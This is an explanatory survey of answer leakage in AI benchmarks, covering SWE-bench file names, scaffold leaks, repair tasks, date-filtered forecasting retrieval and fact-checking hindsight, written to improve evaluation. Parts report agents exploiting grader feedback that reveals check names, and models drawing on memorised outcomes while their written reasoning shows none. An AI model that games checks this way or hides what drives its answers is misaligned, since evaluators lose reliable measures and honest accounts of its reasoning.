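*BioPhys-Bridge* (Xu, 2026) is a benchmark of 500 cases from published biophysics research. Each case stores numbered passages from a paper and a structured analysis that gives the main equation, the direction of the physical effect and the biological mechanism. The model has to answer a question about the research and cite the passages that support its answer. Some fields outside the answer key often contained the answer, so Xu had to decide what to do with them.

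The prompt must exclude the gold answer, the gold citations and the experts' notes. Whether to include the equation is harder to decide. A researcher reading the paper would have it, and it might help a model reason about the evidence, but one type of task asks the model to derive a result, and the stored equation sometimes matches the gold answer. Xu therefore leaves the equation, direction and mechanism out of the prompts used for the main results. A second mode includes them, for diagnosis only. Running a model in both modes would show how much those fields reveal.

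The code that builds the prompts works from public views, which are reduced copies of each case and task without the gold fields. Automatic tests fail if the gold answer, gold citations or expert notes reach any text the model reads. Checking fields is more practical than searching the prompt for the gold citations, because those citations normally appear in the list of passages the model chooses from.

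The benchmark also rejects any record with a field that its schema (the formal description of a valid record) doesn't define, so a stray `reviewer_note` would cause an error before anyone had to decide whether to show it. But neither the schema nor the tests would catch a hint in the wording of a question. GPT-4o helped turn the source papers into structured records, including the tasks, so a phrase from an answer could have ended up in a question, much as the datasheet curators' answers ended up in their descriptions.

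A paper in the test set typically has about 206 numbered passages, and the prompt includes 48 of them. A simple program chooses them by comparing their words with the words in the question, the research topic and the type of task. It has no access to the gold citations, so the selection can't reveal them, but it sometimes leaves out passages that the model needs. Of the 267 gold passages for the 154 test tasks, 234 (87.6%) are in the prompt. In 27 tasks, at least one is missing, so the model cannot get full marks.

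The main score, called F1, penalises both missing and unnecessary citations:

F1 = 2 × correct citations ÷ (citations given + gold citations)

If a task has two gold passages and the filter removes one, the best possible answer cites only the other. Its score is 2 × 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or about 0.67. Averaged over all the tasks, the highest possible score is 0.916. The best model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, scored 0.360, and always citing the three passages that best match the question's words scored 0.188. The missing passages explain only a small part of the models' low scores.

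The filter probably also makes the test easier, because it keeps passages that share words with the question and drops those whose relevance is less obvious. A benchmark of scientific reasoning should include some of these less obvious passages. The comparison between models is fair because they all choose from the same 48 passages, but the scores don't measure how well they would find evidence in a whole paper.

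Putting the 33 missing passages back by hand would raise the maximum to 1 but create a new leak. Among 48 passages chosen for their similarity to the question, one that shares few words with it would stand out, and a model could learn that the odd one is usually right. If the same program chose more passages for every task, it would recover some of the missing evidence without making it stand out, but the prompts would be longer.

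## Bug reports: file names and fixes that come with real data

In the datasheet benchmark, the designers put the answers into the prompts. A benchmark made from real bug reports can contain answers that its designers didn't add, because the person who reported the bug may have named the faulty file or suggested a fix. Those details may give the answer away, but removing them changes the report that a real developer would read.

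The best-known benchmark of this kind is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports, called issues, from open-source Python projects. The model has to change a project's code to fix the problem and pass the tests. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes it as a central benchmark for coding agents, but cites an OpenAI analysis of why it no longer reliably measures the strongest models' abilities. One worry is that the issues and their fixes are public, so a model may have seen them in training.

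If models remember the benchmark, they should identify the faulty files more easily from its issues than from similar issues in the same projects. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*. They first had to deal with issues that name the faulty file, since a model can read the name in the prompt without having to remember it.

### A similar bug for every benchmark task

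The researchers sampled 200 benchmark tasks and tried to match each with a control issue from the same project that had also led to an accepted bug fix but was not in SWE-bench. The two fixes had to be merged within a year of each other, and the number of files they changed could differ by at most one. The two issues could differ in length by at most 200 words. The researchers found controls for 199 of the tasks among 5,172 candidates.

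The prompt contains the project's name and the text of the issue, but no links or numbers that identify the issue or its fix. The model predicts up to three source files that the fix changed. The main measure is Top-3 accuracy, the share of issues for which at least one guess is right. The model can't open the project or search the web, so a correct guess has to come from the issue text or from what the model learned in training.

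A program searched each issue for the full path or file name of the gold files, which are the files that the accepted fix changed. It found at least one gold file in 63 of the 199 benchmark issues (31.7%) and 57 of the 199 controls (28.6%).

The researchers dropped a pair if either of its issues named a gold file. This removed 98 pairs, 22 in which both issues named a gold file and 76 in which only one did. They later removed one more pair because its two issues described the same fault, leaving 100. They had finished the matching and the leak screen before seeing any of the models' answers.

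| Model | Benchmark issues | Controls | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71% | 61% | 10 points | −3 to 23 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64% | 57% | 7 points | −7 to 21 |

Both intervals include zero, but they also include gaps of more than 20 points, so the data can't show whether the models have an advantage on the benchmark. The intervals are wider when each of the ten projects, rather than each pair, has equal weight. GPT-4.1's first guess was right 16 points more often on benchmark issues, with an interval of 2 to 30 points. That was one of several secondary measures, and its interval includes zero when the projects have equal weight.

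Even a clear gap would not prove that the models remembered the benchmark. Human reviewers had chosen the SWE-bench Verified issues for being well specified, but nobody had screened the controls that way, and clearer issues would make the files easier to find. Yang and colleagues therefore call the result inconclusive and make no claim about what was in the training data.

### Why both issues have to go

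A researcher worried about leaks in SWE-bench might screen only the benchmark issues. The controls would then keep their file names, and the comparison would favour them. To see how much this could matter, suppose that a model always finds a file that the issue names, and that issues with and without file names are otherwise equally hard. The formula for leaks that affect only some items, applied to GPT-4.1's results on the clean pairs, then gives these scores:

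| Issues screened | Benchmark | Controls | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 71% | 61% | 10 points |
| Neither | 80% | 72% | 8 points |
| Benchmark only | 71% | 72% | −1 point |
| Controls only | 80% | 61% | 19 points |

Screening only the benchmark would eliminate the gap, and screening only the controls would nearly double it. With no screening, the gap changes much less, because the two sets of issues contain file names at almost the same rate. Yang and colleagues therefore treat the screen as a way to keep the measurement fair, not as evidence that SWE-bench is unusually leaky.

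Removing issues that name a file from only one side would distort the comparison even if the models ignored file names. Such issues tend to be long, so that side would be left with short issues and the other with a mixture. The researchers had matched the pairs on length to avoid such differences. Dropping whole pairs preserves the match, but it also removes 35 benchmark issues that contained no file name and were paired with a control that did.

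Losing half the pairs also makes the intervals about 1.4 times as wide. But under the table's assumptions, keeping every pair would have shrunk GPT-4.1's gap to about 8 points, with an interval of 8 or 9 points in each direction, so the answer would probably still have been unclear.

### What the screen removed along with the file names

The pairs that passed the screen differ from the original 199. The benchmark issues among them are shorter, averaging 172 words compared with 328 for those excluded. Longer reports have more room for a file name, and many may be long because they include a stack trace, the list of function calls under way when the program failed.

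Projects also differ in how often their issues name files. The counts below follow from the percentages in the paper's appendix.

| Project | Pairs before | Pairs excluded | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphinx | 30 | 8 (26.7%) | 22 |
| scikit-learn | 25 | 19 (76.0%) | 6 |

Sphinx, a documentation tool, and scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, differed the most of the ten projects in how many of their pairs remained after cleaning. They started with similar numbers, but Sphinx ended with almost four times as many. A model that knows Sphinx well would score higher on the cleaned set for that reason alone.

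This makes it risky to measure a leak by comparing scores before and after removing the affected items. If accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, the model may have been reading the file names, or the longer issues may have been easier because they described the fault in more detail. Yang and colleagues avoid this by limiting their conclusions to shorter issues in which neither member of the pair names the file.

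The screen has a less obvious effect on the stack traces that remain. In this invented and shortened example, a shop's website fails when a customer pays:

```
shop/checkout.py, line 88, in pay
    send_invoice(customer, total)
shop/billing.py, line 41, in send_invoice
    amount = round(total, 2)
TypeError: total is text, not a number
```

If the developers fixed the fault in `billing.py`, the screen finds that name in the trace and drops the pair. If the real fault was in `forms.py`, which had read the total from a web form as text, the screen finds no match and keeps the issue, although the trace names two files that the fix didn't touch. Because the screen removes only traces that contain the right answer, traces that name only the wrong files are more common in the cleaned set than in ordinary bug reports, and a model that relies on stack traces will do worse on it than in practice.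 This affects both sides of the comparison, so it need not bias the gap, but the accuracies of 71% and 61% don't show how often GPT-4.1 would find the right file in everyday work.

The search also misses some hints. An issue with the line `from shop.billing import send_invoice` identifies the file as clearly as a path does, but the search doesn't match it because the line has dots instead of slashes and doesn't contain `billing.py`. A distinctive function name could also be enough for a model that knows the project to identify the file. Yang and colleagues therefore call their rates lower bounds. The search can also flag an issue wrongly, because a large project may have several files called `utils.py` and the issue may mention a different one from the file in the fix.

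Instead of dropping the pairs, a program could mask the names by replacing every file name in every issue with an opaque identifier, such as "file A". It would have to mask all of them, because masking only the gold file's name would mark that file as the answer. This would keep the long issues and all ten projects in their original proportions, but the model would read bug reports that no developer would see.

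Keeping the leaky pairs and reporting them separately would preserve the original text. Yang and colleagues report answers only for the pairs that passed the screen. Running both models on the 98 excluded pairs would have taken 392 more short answers and given some idea of how much the file names help.

### Leaks in the software around the task

The test's software also adds text to a model's prompt, such as instructions and solved examples. For agents, the prompts, tools and control code around the model are called a scaffold. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine agent benchmarks on a shared system, each with one or two scaffolds. Yang and colleagues audited these nine configurations for three kinds of exposure: answers models could have seen in training, answers an agent could look up during the test, and answers that the prompts or scaffold supplied.

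The audit rated each kind of exposure as open, partial, closed or unknown for each configuration. "Closed" required complete evidence that no answer could get through, so missing records counted as unknown. None of the 27 ratings was "closed", but this standard is strict, and "open" or "partial" only means a leak was possible. For prompts and scaffolds, the audit rated four configurations as open, two as partial and three as unknown.

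In the four open configurations, the researchers confirmed that a leak had actually happened.

| Benchmark | Task | Version with the leak | What leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | Airline customer service | Current | Test tasks in the solved examples |
| AssistantBench | Finding information on the web | Current | Gold answer rated partly visible to the agent |
| SciCode | Programming scientific algorithms | Current | No description |
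| USACO | Competitive programming | An earlier one | No description |

Yang and colleagues don't describe the leaked material in any of the four cases. The entry for AssistantBench comes from a note on how they settled a disagreement about their ratings, and the one for TAU-bench comes from Kapoor and colleagues, who found that leak.

The researchers had tested TAU-bench with the official few-shot agent, whose prompt includes a few solved examples loaded from a file in the benchmark's code. After spending about $1,000 on the runs, they had a language model search the logs for suspicious behaviour and discovered that the file contained tasks from the test set. They discarded all the results from that agent. The leaderboard's *TAU-bench Airline* page records their removal on 8 December 2025 and now lists results from a different agent. The audit still rates the leak as current, probably because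 it covers the scaffold's code as well as the published scores.

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that automatic log analysis is essential, and say that the flaw would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Log analysis did find the leak, but a check that takes much less work could have found it before the first run. Both the examples and the test tasks were stored in files, and a short script can look for tasks that appear in both. Yang and colleagues made comparisons of this kind, looking for exact matches and shared five-word sequences. They treated each match as something for a person to check, since two airline tasks can share a lot of wording without being the same task.

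The count of four depends on judgment and on the standard of evidence. Two of the researchers rated every configuration separately, and they initially agreed on whether a leak had occurred, and of which kind, in only four of the nine cases. Kapoor and colleagues reported eight cases in which agents working on AssistantBench found a gold answer online, either in a copy of the dataset or in a paper. Yang and colleagues nevertheless list no confirmed case of an agent looking up answers in any of the nine configurations. They accept only evidence tied to a particular configuration, and for another benchmark they set aside 29 recorded visits to copies of the dataset because the visits came from a different scaffold.

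### Rules for what a repair task may contain

Yang and colleagues had to treat a file name as a leak because it was the answer. *Repairing Model Context Protocol Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) presents a benchmark in which the answer is a working repair. It contains 60 real faults from 25 projects that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to outside tools and services. An agent receives a description of the fault and a copy of the faulty code. A hidden program then checks whether the software behaves correctly, regardless of which files the agent changed.

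The researchers wrote rules for what could go into the description.

| Stays in | Comes out |
|---|---|
| Error messages and stack traces, including file names | Comments that say which function to change |
| Steps that reproduce the fault | Confirmed causes of the fault |
| Expected and actual behaviour | Links to the fix and excerpts from it |
| Earlier discussion that clarifies the failure | Discussion from after the fix |

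Under these rules, the prompt would include the trace from the shop's website, with both file names. It would not include a comment such as "convert the total to a number in `read_form`", even if a customer had posted it on the day of the failure.

To apply the rules, the researchers first used a date cutoff, as forecasting tests also do for web pages. A program withheld the 97 of 1,117 pieces of text that were written after work on the repair had begun. One author then read the resulting descriptions for the 60 initial candidates and flagged 19 for revealing the solution.

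Nearly a third of the descriptions still contained a leak after the cutoff. A date can separate discussion before a fix from discussion after it, but people often work out the cause of a fault before anyone starts on the repair, and some reporters suggest a fix in their first message. The researchers rewrote the 19 descriptions that contained leaks, and all passed a second review.

Sometimes no description can make a bug clear without revealing the fix. One issue, from a project that connects language models to robots, was too vague on its own. The only discussion that made the failure clear also gave the solution, so the researchers replaced the task. Like the file-name screen, this affects which tasks are selected, because the benchmark can't include faults that people could explain only by solving them. Only three candidates had to be replaced at this stage, though, and most of the leaky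 descriptions could be repaired.

Taraghi and colleagues acknowledge that a single author did all of this reviewing, which is weaker than review by independent experts. A second reader would also have shown how consistently people apply the rules. The line between a symptom and a cause is not always clear. For example, "the server seems to read the total as text" could be either.

### What the checking program sent back

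The rules cover the description, but one of the two agents in the study also received output from the program that checks the repairs, including error messages and the names of individual checks. The agent received this output after each failed attempt and could make up to eight attempts per run.

In one example from Taraghi and colleagues, the fault came from the Python version in the project's container, the packaged environment that the software runs in. The agent's first attempt kept Python 3.14 and failed, but it then switched to Python 3.13 and passed. One of the checks was called `uses_python_313_image`. The researchers use this case to show that the feedback can reveal the names of checks and the values they found. A check name like this one is close to an instruction, and a comment saying "use the Python 3.13 image" would have broken their rules for the description.

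In the study's main comparison, the agent with feedback repaired 34 of the 60 faults in its first run on each task, while a simpler agent using the same model repaired 18. The agent with feedback also had special tools for inspecting this type of software, so its advantage could come from the tools, the feedback or both.

The attempt counts give little reason to credit the tools with most of the difference. Only 17 of the 34 successful repairs passed the first check, about as many as the simpler agent managed with its single submission. The other 17 passed after at least one failure and the feedback that followed. This is not a fair test of the tools, because an agent that can try again may submit unfinished work, and the software submitted a repair automatically if the agent had waited too long. Taraghi and colleagues note that they compared two complete systems and did not measure the effect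 of any one part.

Returning only "pass" or "fail" would separate the benefit of another attempt from the benefit of reading the checks. Neutral names, such as `check_3`, would be a smaller change, but the output values could still reveal the answer. Developers normally see the names of failing tests, so detailed feedback is realistic when the tests already exist. But here the researchers wrote the checks after studying the developers' fix, so the developers didn't have them when they repaired the fault.

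### When a clue is part of the task

Yang and colleagues ran a second test on the same pairs of issues, in which the model had to reconstruct the code of the fix. This time the prompt named a file that the fix had changed, because finding the file was no longer the task. The screen searched the issues for lines of code from the fix instead, and removed 18 of the 199 pairs. Bug reports in this sample thus named the faulty file far more often than they contained a recognisable line of the solution. (The test itself produced no usable result. The scoring program recognised only one of the five answers that human reviewers judged to reproduce part of the fix.)

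There is a good case for keeping file names in stack traces in a repair test. A developer would have the trace and read it as part of the job. The trace shows where the program failed, which may not be where the fault is, so the agent still has to work out the cause. Removing the names would make the task harder in a way unrelated to repairing software.

A reporter's suggested fix is harder to classify. Real developers receive such suggestions too, and an assistant that ignored them would be less useful. But if the suggestion is right, an agent can pass by copying it, so the score doesn't show whether the agent could have found the fix itself. Taraghi and colleagues remove suggestions, which suits a test of diagnosis, but a test of how well an agent handles ordinary bug reports should keep them.

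It should then keep the wrong suggestions as well. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), which studies how agents act on false information, notes that issue descriptions in SWE-bench are often incomplete, ambiguous or misleading. It uses them to test whether an agent checks a plausible but mistaken explanation against the code. If a designer removed every correct suggestion and left the mistaken ones, the reporter's advice would only mislead agents, as with the stack traces that survive the file-name screen.

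Whether this happens depends partly on what the screener knows. A program that has the gold answer can remove only the clues that match it. In the first review of the repair benchmark, the reviewer worked from the description and the evidence from before the fix, and could remove an instruction to change a particular function without knowing whether it was right. But such a reviewer can miss a clue that only someone who knows the answer would recognise, such as a version number that happens to be the one in the fix. Using both methods would catch more clues, provided the reviewer removes all suggestions of a given kind before anyone looks at the answer.

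Designers can also measure how much a report gives away by showing it in stages. For *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, human experts divided each SWE-bench Verified issue into pieces, ordered from broad to specific, and revealed them one round at a time to a model that could not see the project's code. The aim was to detect memory of the benchmark, so the prompt included the task's identifier, which Yang and colleagues had removed. A model that names the right file after reading only a vague first sentence probably remembers it. If the model succeeds only after a particular piece appears, that piece is the one to examine for a leak.

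## Forecasting: keeping later events out of retrieved pages

Nearly a third of the bug descriptions in the repair benchmark contained hints despite the date cutoff, but the researchers could read and rewrite the descriptions before any agent ran. Researchers often can't do this in forecasting tests, because the model searches the web during the test and nobody knows in advance which pages it will read.

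The cleanest way to test forecasting is to ask about events that haven't happened yet, but the answers may take months or years to arrive. Many researchers therefore ask about past events and have the model answer as if it were an earlier day, called the cutoff date. If the model reads a page that reports what happened after that date, it can look up the answer instead of predicting it.

A designer could keep later events out of retrieved pages by saving a fixed collection of pages before the outcomes are known. The model could then search only those pages, and each new batch of questions would need a new collection. Live search gives the model the whole web, but the designer has to check the pages for later events while the test is running.

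### A page's date and the date of its facts

Designers who use live search usually rely on the search engine's date filter. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested the filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They set the cutoff to the day each question opened and collected roughly 100 pages per question. A language model then rated how much each page revealed. About a third of the pages contained information from after the cutoff. At least one page gave the answer outright for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

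The filters go by the date of the page, but a leak depends on the date of the facts in it.

| Question | Cutoff | Page that passed the filter | Later information on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will North Korea launch another intercontinental missile before 2024? | Nov 2021 | Missile database first published in 2017 | Launches up to 2023, added in updates |
| The same | Nov 2021 | Article from 2016 | A "related articles" snippet about a launch in December 2023 |
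| Will another state join NATO before 2024? | Nov 2021 | Page marked as last updated in 2020 | Finland joined in 2023 |
| Will there be a US–Iran war by 2024? | Oct 2021 | Timeline of the conflict | The timeline runs to 2025 and lists no war |

Rechecking the date printed on each page would not have caught the NATO page, because the printed date was wrong. The timeline is even harder to catch, because a reader can infer from its complete list of events that the war never came, though no sentence in it says so.

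Audits can also flag pages that leak nothing, since an old page can mention a later date harmlessly. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, describes a page about June weather that was retrieved for a question with a March cutoff. One model flagged it as a leak, but a second recognised that the page described the usual June climate, not that year's weather. Murphy concludes that a leak detector has to distinguish an observed event from a general or scheduled one, which cannot be done by comparing dates.

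To measure how leaked answers affect forecasts, El Lahib and colleagues used 93 yes-or-no questions for which Google had returned at least one page with the answer. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The model scored 0.24 without any pages, 0.24 with only leak-free pages and 0.11 with only the pages that leaked most.

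The last figure shows how much a leak can help, but not how much leaks inflate scores on an ordinary test. The researchers selected questions because they had leaks, and the model read about five leaky pages per question with no leak-free ones to distract it. The same model rated the pages and made the forecasts, so it may have misread some pages the same way both times.

### A second filter that reads the pages

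*OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), first published in May 2026 and later revised, combines a date filter with a content filter. Its test has 300 questions about events between March and September 2026, each with a fixed set of possible answers. The paper evaluates 15 models, some at several reasoning settings, for a total of 27 configurations.

The program sets the cutoff to the day before the recorded date of the outcome. The tested model writes the search query, and the program adds the cutoff to it, so the model can't change the date. Each run allows up to four searches with five results each. A smaller model (Qwen 3.6 Flash or 3.8 Flash) screens each result before the tested model sees it. Its instructions are to drop any result that mentions something after the cutoff, including scheduled events and speculation, and to drop a result when in doubt.

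The program also drops a result if the filter model doesn't return a usable verdict. If no results are left, it deletes the search engine's summary of the results, which could otherwise reveal a fact from a page that the filter removed.

The filter model never receives the question, the possible answers or the correct answer. If it were given the correct answer, it might remove legitimate early evidence for supporting that answer, much as the file-name screen for bug reports removed only the stack traces that named the right file.

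To see how much each filter matters, Ma and colleagues ran four models without search, with both filters, and with the date filter alone. They saved the search results in advance so that both search conditions used the same pages. The scale runs from 0 to 100, and random guessing would score about 34.

| Model | No search | Both filters | Date filter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 45.5 | 56.1 | 72.5 |
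| Kimi K2.5 | 41.5 | 58.1 | 73.2 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 42.2 | 60.8 | 73.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 41.1 | 58.9 | 72.0 |

Scores were 13 to 16 points higher without the content filter, a larger difference than the 11 points between the best and worst of the 27 configurations in the main test. A reader comparing two published forecasting scores therefore needs to know how each team filtered its pages.

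Not all of those 13 to 16 points come from leaks. The content filter removed nearly 60% of the results, and because its instructions were strict, it also removed some legitimate evidence, such as a race calendar or an expert's prediction that a forecaster could have read before the cutoff. The comparison can't separate the effect of losing this evidence from the effect of removing the leaks.

### What got through, and what the filter wrongly removed

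The researchers then audited a random sample of 10,000 results that had passed both filters in the main test. They counted a result as a leak if it stated a fact dated after the cutoff, but did not count schedules or predictions. GPT 6.1 Sol flagged 137 results, or 1.37%. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in a sample of 1,000 results that the model had not flagged.

The paper traces two cases in detail that show problems this rate does not cover. In the first, GPT-OSS 120B had to name the nominees for a Hugo Award, a science-fiction prize, with a cutoff of 15 April 2026. The filter removed a page from September 2025 because it wrongly judged that date to be later than the cutoff. This error caused no leak, but it left the model with less to work with. The model searched four times, received a total of four results and named only one of the four correct nominees. The removed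 page could not have listed nominees announced the following April, but it might have helped the model work out which series were eligible. The audit examined only the results that the filter had kept, so it can't show how often the filter wrongly removed pages.

The second case is a question about the top three drivers in the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix. The dataset recorded the outcome on 8 June, so the last permitted day was 7 June. A race report dated 7 June named all three drivers, and the filter correctly allowed it. GPT-5.3 Codex on its low reasoning setting found the report and got full marks in all three runs. On its default setting, the same model answered without searching and got no marks.

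The error in the Monaco question is in the dataset. The filter could not have corrected it, because a filter can only enforce the date it is given. The report would not count towards the 1.37%, since nothing in it is dated after the cutoff. Someone building the dataset could have caught the error by checking when each answer first became public. Ma and colleagues kept the question in their results because removing questions after seeing the answers would have changed what they were scoring. The question has little effect on the totals. It is worth 3 of 528 points, so it accounts for about 0.6 of the 7.1 percentage points by which the low setting beat the default.

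### How much a rate of 1.37% matters

The human check of 1,000 unflagged results does not rule out leaks that GPT 6.1 Sol missed. If a share *m* of the unflagged results contained leaks, the chance of drawing 1,000 clean ones would be (1 − *m*)^1000, which falls to 5% when *m* is about 0.3%. At that rate there would be about 30 more leaks among the 9,863 unflagged results, bringing the total to about 167 in 10,000, or 1.7%. The model would then have caught only about 82% of the leaks, even though every result it flagged was a real leak. Ma and colleagues likewise say that their check does not establish how many leaks the model missed.

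Leaks can affect many runs even when few results leak, because each run involves several results. If each result leaks independently with probability *r*, the chance that a run with *n* results contains at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

| Results read in a run | At a leak rate of 1.37% | At a leak rate of 1.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9% | 11% |
| 20 | 24% | 29% |
| 50 | 50% | 58% |

The rows for 20 and 50 results are illustrations. A run in this test could retrieve at most 20 results before filtering, and in the four-model comparison only about seven per run remained afterward. Independence between leaks is also an assumption. Leaks probably cluster around widely reported events, in which case fewer runs would contain a leak, but those runs would often contain several.

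Many leaks would do no harm, because the audit counted any later fact, whether or not it helped answer the question. Even among questions they had selected for having at least one page that gave the answer directly, El Lahib and colleagues found fewer than three such pages per question, out of about 100.

A rough upper bound on the effect of leaks assumes that 9% of runs contain one, that every leak reveals the answer and that the model always uses it. A model with a true success rate of 60% would then appear to reach just under 64%. This increase is much smaller than the effect of removing the content filter, but the top three configurations in the main test are within one point of each other. They may not benefit equally from leaks, because a model that searches more has more chances to encounter one, and the average number of searches per run ranged from 2.2 to 4.0 across the configurations.

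### An audit that found no leaks

Chen, Zhao and colleagues report a cleaner result from simpler checks in *LEAP* (September 2026). Their method has a model assess each piece of evidence separately, then combines the assessments with a formula. They restricted the search to material from before each question's cutoff. A program then compared every retrieved page's timestamp with the cutoff and searched the text for wording that suggested a later date or revealed the answer. It found no cutoff violations and no suspected leaks.

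The timestamp check confirms that the date restriction worked as intended. But it would also have passed the NATO page marked 2020, and probably the missile database if its timestamp was still 2017. The phrase search could catch some of these pages, depending on its list of phrases. However, a plain statement such as "Finland joined in 2023" can reveal a later event without any telltale wording, and the US–Iran timeline had no revealing sentence. The paper gives no error rate for the search and describes no human check of the pages that passed.

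El Lahib and colleagues found later information in a third of date-filtered pages, so a count of zero could easily mean that the checks missed it. The zero could also have other causes. Chen and colleagues measure the time from collecting evidence to the outcome, so they may have collected some pages before the events happened, when there was nothing to leak. Also, 190 of their 347 tasks come from GAIA and BrowseComp, two sets of research questions with fixed answers. For those tasks, the cutoff only limits the search, and a copy of the benchmark's answers published before the cutoff would be a more serious leak.

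The result therefore supports only the claim that the pages had acceptable dates and contained none of the listed phrases. Both methods compared in the paper used the same evidence, but a leak the checks missed could still have helped one more than the other.

### Evidence published after a claim

Fact-checking has the same problem, since a model judging a claim from 2020 may read articles from 2021. In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) used AVeriTeC, a public set of real claims with evidence attached. They had to recover the publication dates themselves and found a reliable date on the page for only 40% of the evidence. Of the dated evidence, 19% was published after the claim.

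Qwen3-14B judged 78.2% of the claims correctly when it had only evidence from before the claim, and 84.4% when it had all the evidence. Only part of this 6.3-point gain (calculated before rounding) comes from hindsight. For 54% of the claims, the researchers could not identify any earlier evidence, so the model had nothing to read in the first condition. The gain was 9.0 points on those claims and 3.1 points on the rest, where the model had some evidence in both conditions. The 3.1 points are an upper limit on the effect of hindsight for those remaining claims, because the first condition also left out evidence that may have been early enough but had no usable date.

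Later evidence produced no measurable gain on a second dataset, QuanTemp++. Only about 4% of its evidence came from after the claims, and for 70% of the claims the model received the same five pieces of evidence in both conditions. A leak test on that dataset alone would have shown little about how much later evidence can help.

Lu and Setiawan also tried to measure how much the model's internal state reveals about what happened later. They gave Qwen3-14B a claim and its early evidence, then compressed the model's internal activity into a short list of numbers, called a representation. A small classifier used the representation to predict whether the claim was true. Another model used a fact-checking article to write a short statement of how events turned out, and they converted that statement into numbers too.

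They then tried to predict the outcome numbers in two ways, once from the evidence alone and once from the evidence and the representation together. They scored each prediction with R², the share of the variation that it accounts for, on claims they had held back from the fitting:

outcome leakage = R² from evidence and representation − R² from evidence alone

Shortening the representation from eight numbers to two cut the leakage from 0.168 to 0.046, while the classifier's macro-F1, which gives true and false claims equal weight, dropped only from 0.61 to 0.58. Most of the outcome information was evidently in parts of the representation that contributed little to the classifier's score. A training penalty designed to remove outcome information worked less well than shortening the representation.

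The measure probably overstates how much the model knows about later events. The representation includes the claim, while the evidence-only prediction does not, so some of the gain may come from knowing the subject that the claim and the outcome statement share. Also, 41% of the outcome statements contained verdict words or negations, despite instructions to avoid them, so a representation that encodes only the model's verdict could help predict those statements. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing two versions of a representation than for judging whether either is free of leaks.

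### What the model remembers

Filtering retrieved pages does not affect what the model learned in training. To test for this knowledge, Lu and Setiawan removed the names from 2,554 claims and asked Qwen3-14B to judge them without evidence. The model labelled 42% of the true claims as true when the names were included and 13% when they were removed. Its overall accuracy fell only from 71% to 68%, because it also rejected more of the false claims, so the change would have been easy to miss from accuracy alone.

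Removing names also makes a claim harder to understand. "Russia has developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19" became a claim that some place had developed a vaccine to fight some person, because the software labeled COVID-19 as a person. As a control, the researchers repeated the test with GPT-2-XL, whose training text ends in 2017, before nearly all of the claims. GPT-2-XL accepted more of the true claims once the names were removed, whereas Qwen accepted fewer. This supports memory as the explanation, although GPT-2-XL is a much weaker model and may respond differently to placeholders for other reasons.

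The simplest remedy would be to tell the model to ignore anything it learned about later events. Liu, Wei and colleagues (May 2025) tested this in *ExAnte* on facts the models had memorised, such as share prices. They asked each model to imagine an earlier date and predict the price a year later, and counted a prediction as leaked if it came suspiciously close to the real price. GPT-4o leaked in 87% of cases when the prompt gave only the date, and in 7% when it also forbade using later information. But the average difference between its predictions and those of human analysts also rose from 72 dollars to 491, so it seems to have avoided leaks partly by giving poor forecasts.

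Other models followed the instruction less reliably. Even with it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked in 44% of the share-price cases. When asked for the exact dates of unpredictable events as if it were a week before each one, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the right date about 97% of the time, with or without the instruction. Liu and colleagues tried five prompting methods, and none stopped the leaks across all tasks and models.

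Newer models have the same problem. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 477 forecasting questions, some settled before the models' training data ended and some afterwards. If an instruction to ignore later events worked, the models would do equally well on both groups. The instruction closed 48% of the performance gap.

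Two checks make it unlikely that the older questions were just easier. Human forecasters on Metaculus did almost equally well on both groups, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243. The second check compared two models on questions from late 2024, after GPT-5.1's training data ended but before DeepSeek-V3.2's did. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions that were new to both.

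Some researchers, including Murphy, look for remembered outcomes in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This can expose a leak but can't rule one out. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the three models trained specifically for reasoning mentioned nothing from after the cutoff in 98.8% of their written reasoning, yet their advantage on the older questions was larger than the other models' (0.097 against 0.067 on the Brier score).

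Better prompts improve how closely models follow a cutoff. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate the cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their dates before answering. They asked Llama 3.3 70B whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with the cutoff set before the event. The share of correct answers rose from 72% to about 90%. But the correct answer was always "No", so a greater tendency to answer "No" would have produced the same improvement. The test also measures only the model's stated answers, and the clean reasoning in the January study shows that a model's output can reveal little about what influences its forecast.

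Choosing questions about events that happened after the model's training data ended is more dependable. Ma and colleagues accept a question only if its cutoff falls on or after the model's recorded knowledge cutoff. *WorldReasoner* (2026) is stricter and excludes any question that opened before the model's training cutoff, because the training data could already include articles about the likely outcome.

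Both rules depend on dates that outsiders can't fully verify. Ma and colleagues note that a company may update a hosted model in a way they can't detect. The rules also leave the fewest usable questions for the newest models. All 300 questions in Ma and colleagues' test were settled by 21 September 2026, so a model trained on data from after that day could not be tested on any of them.

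## Testing the leak detector: false alarms and missed hints

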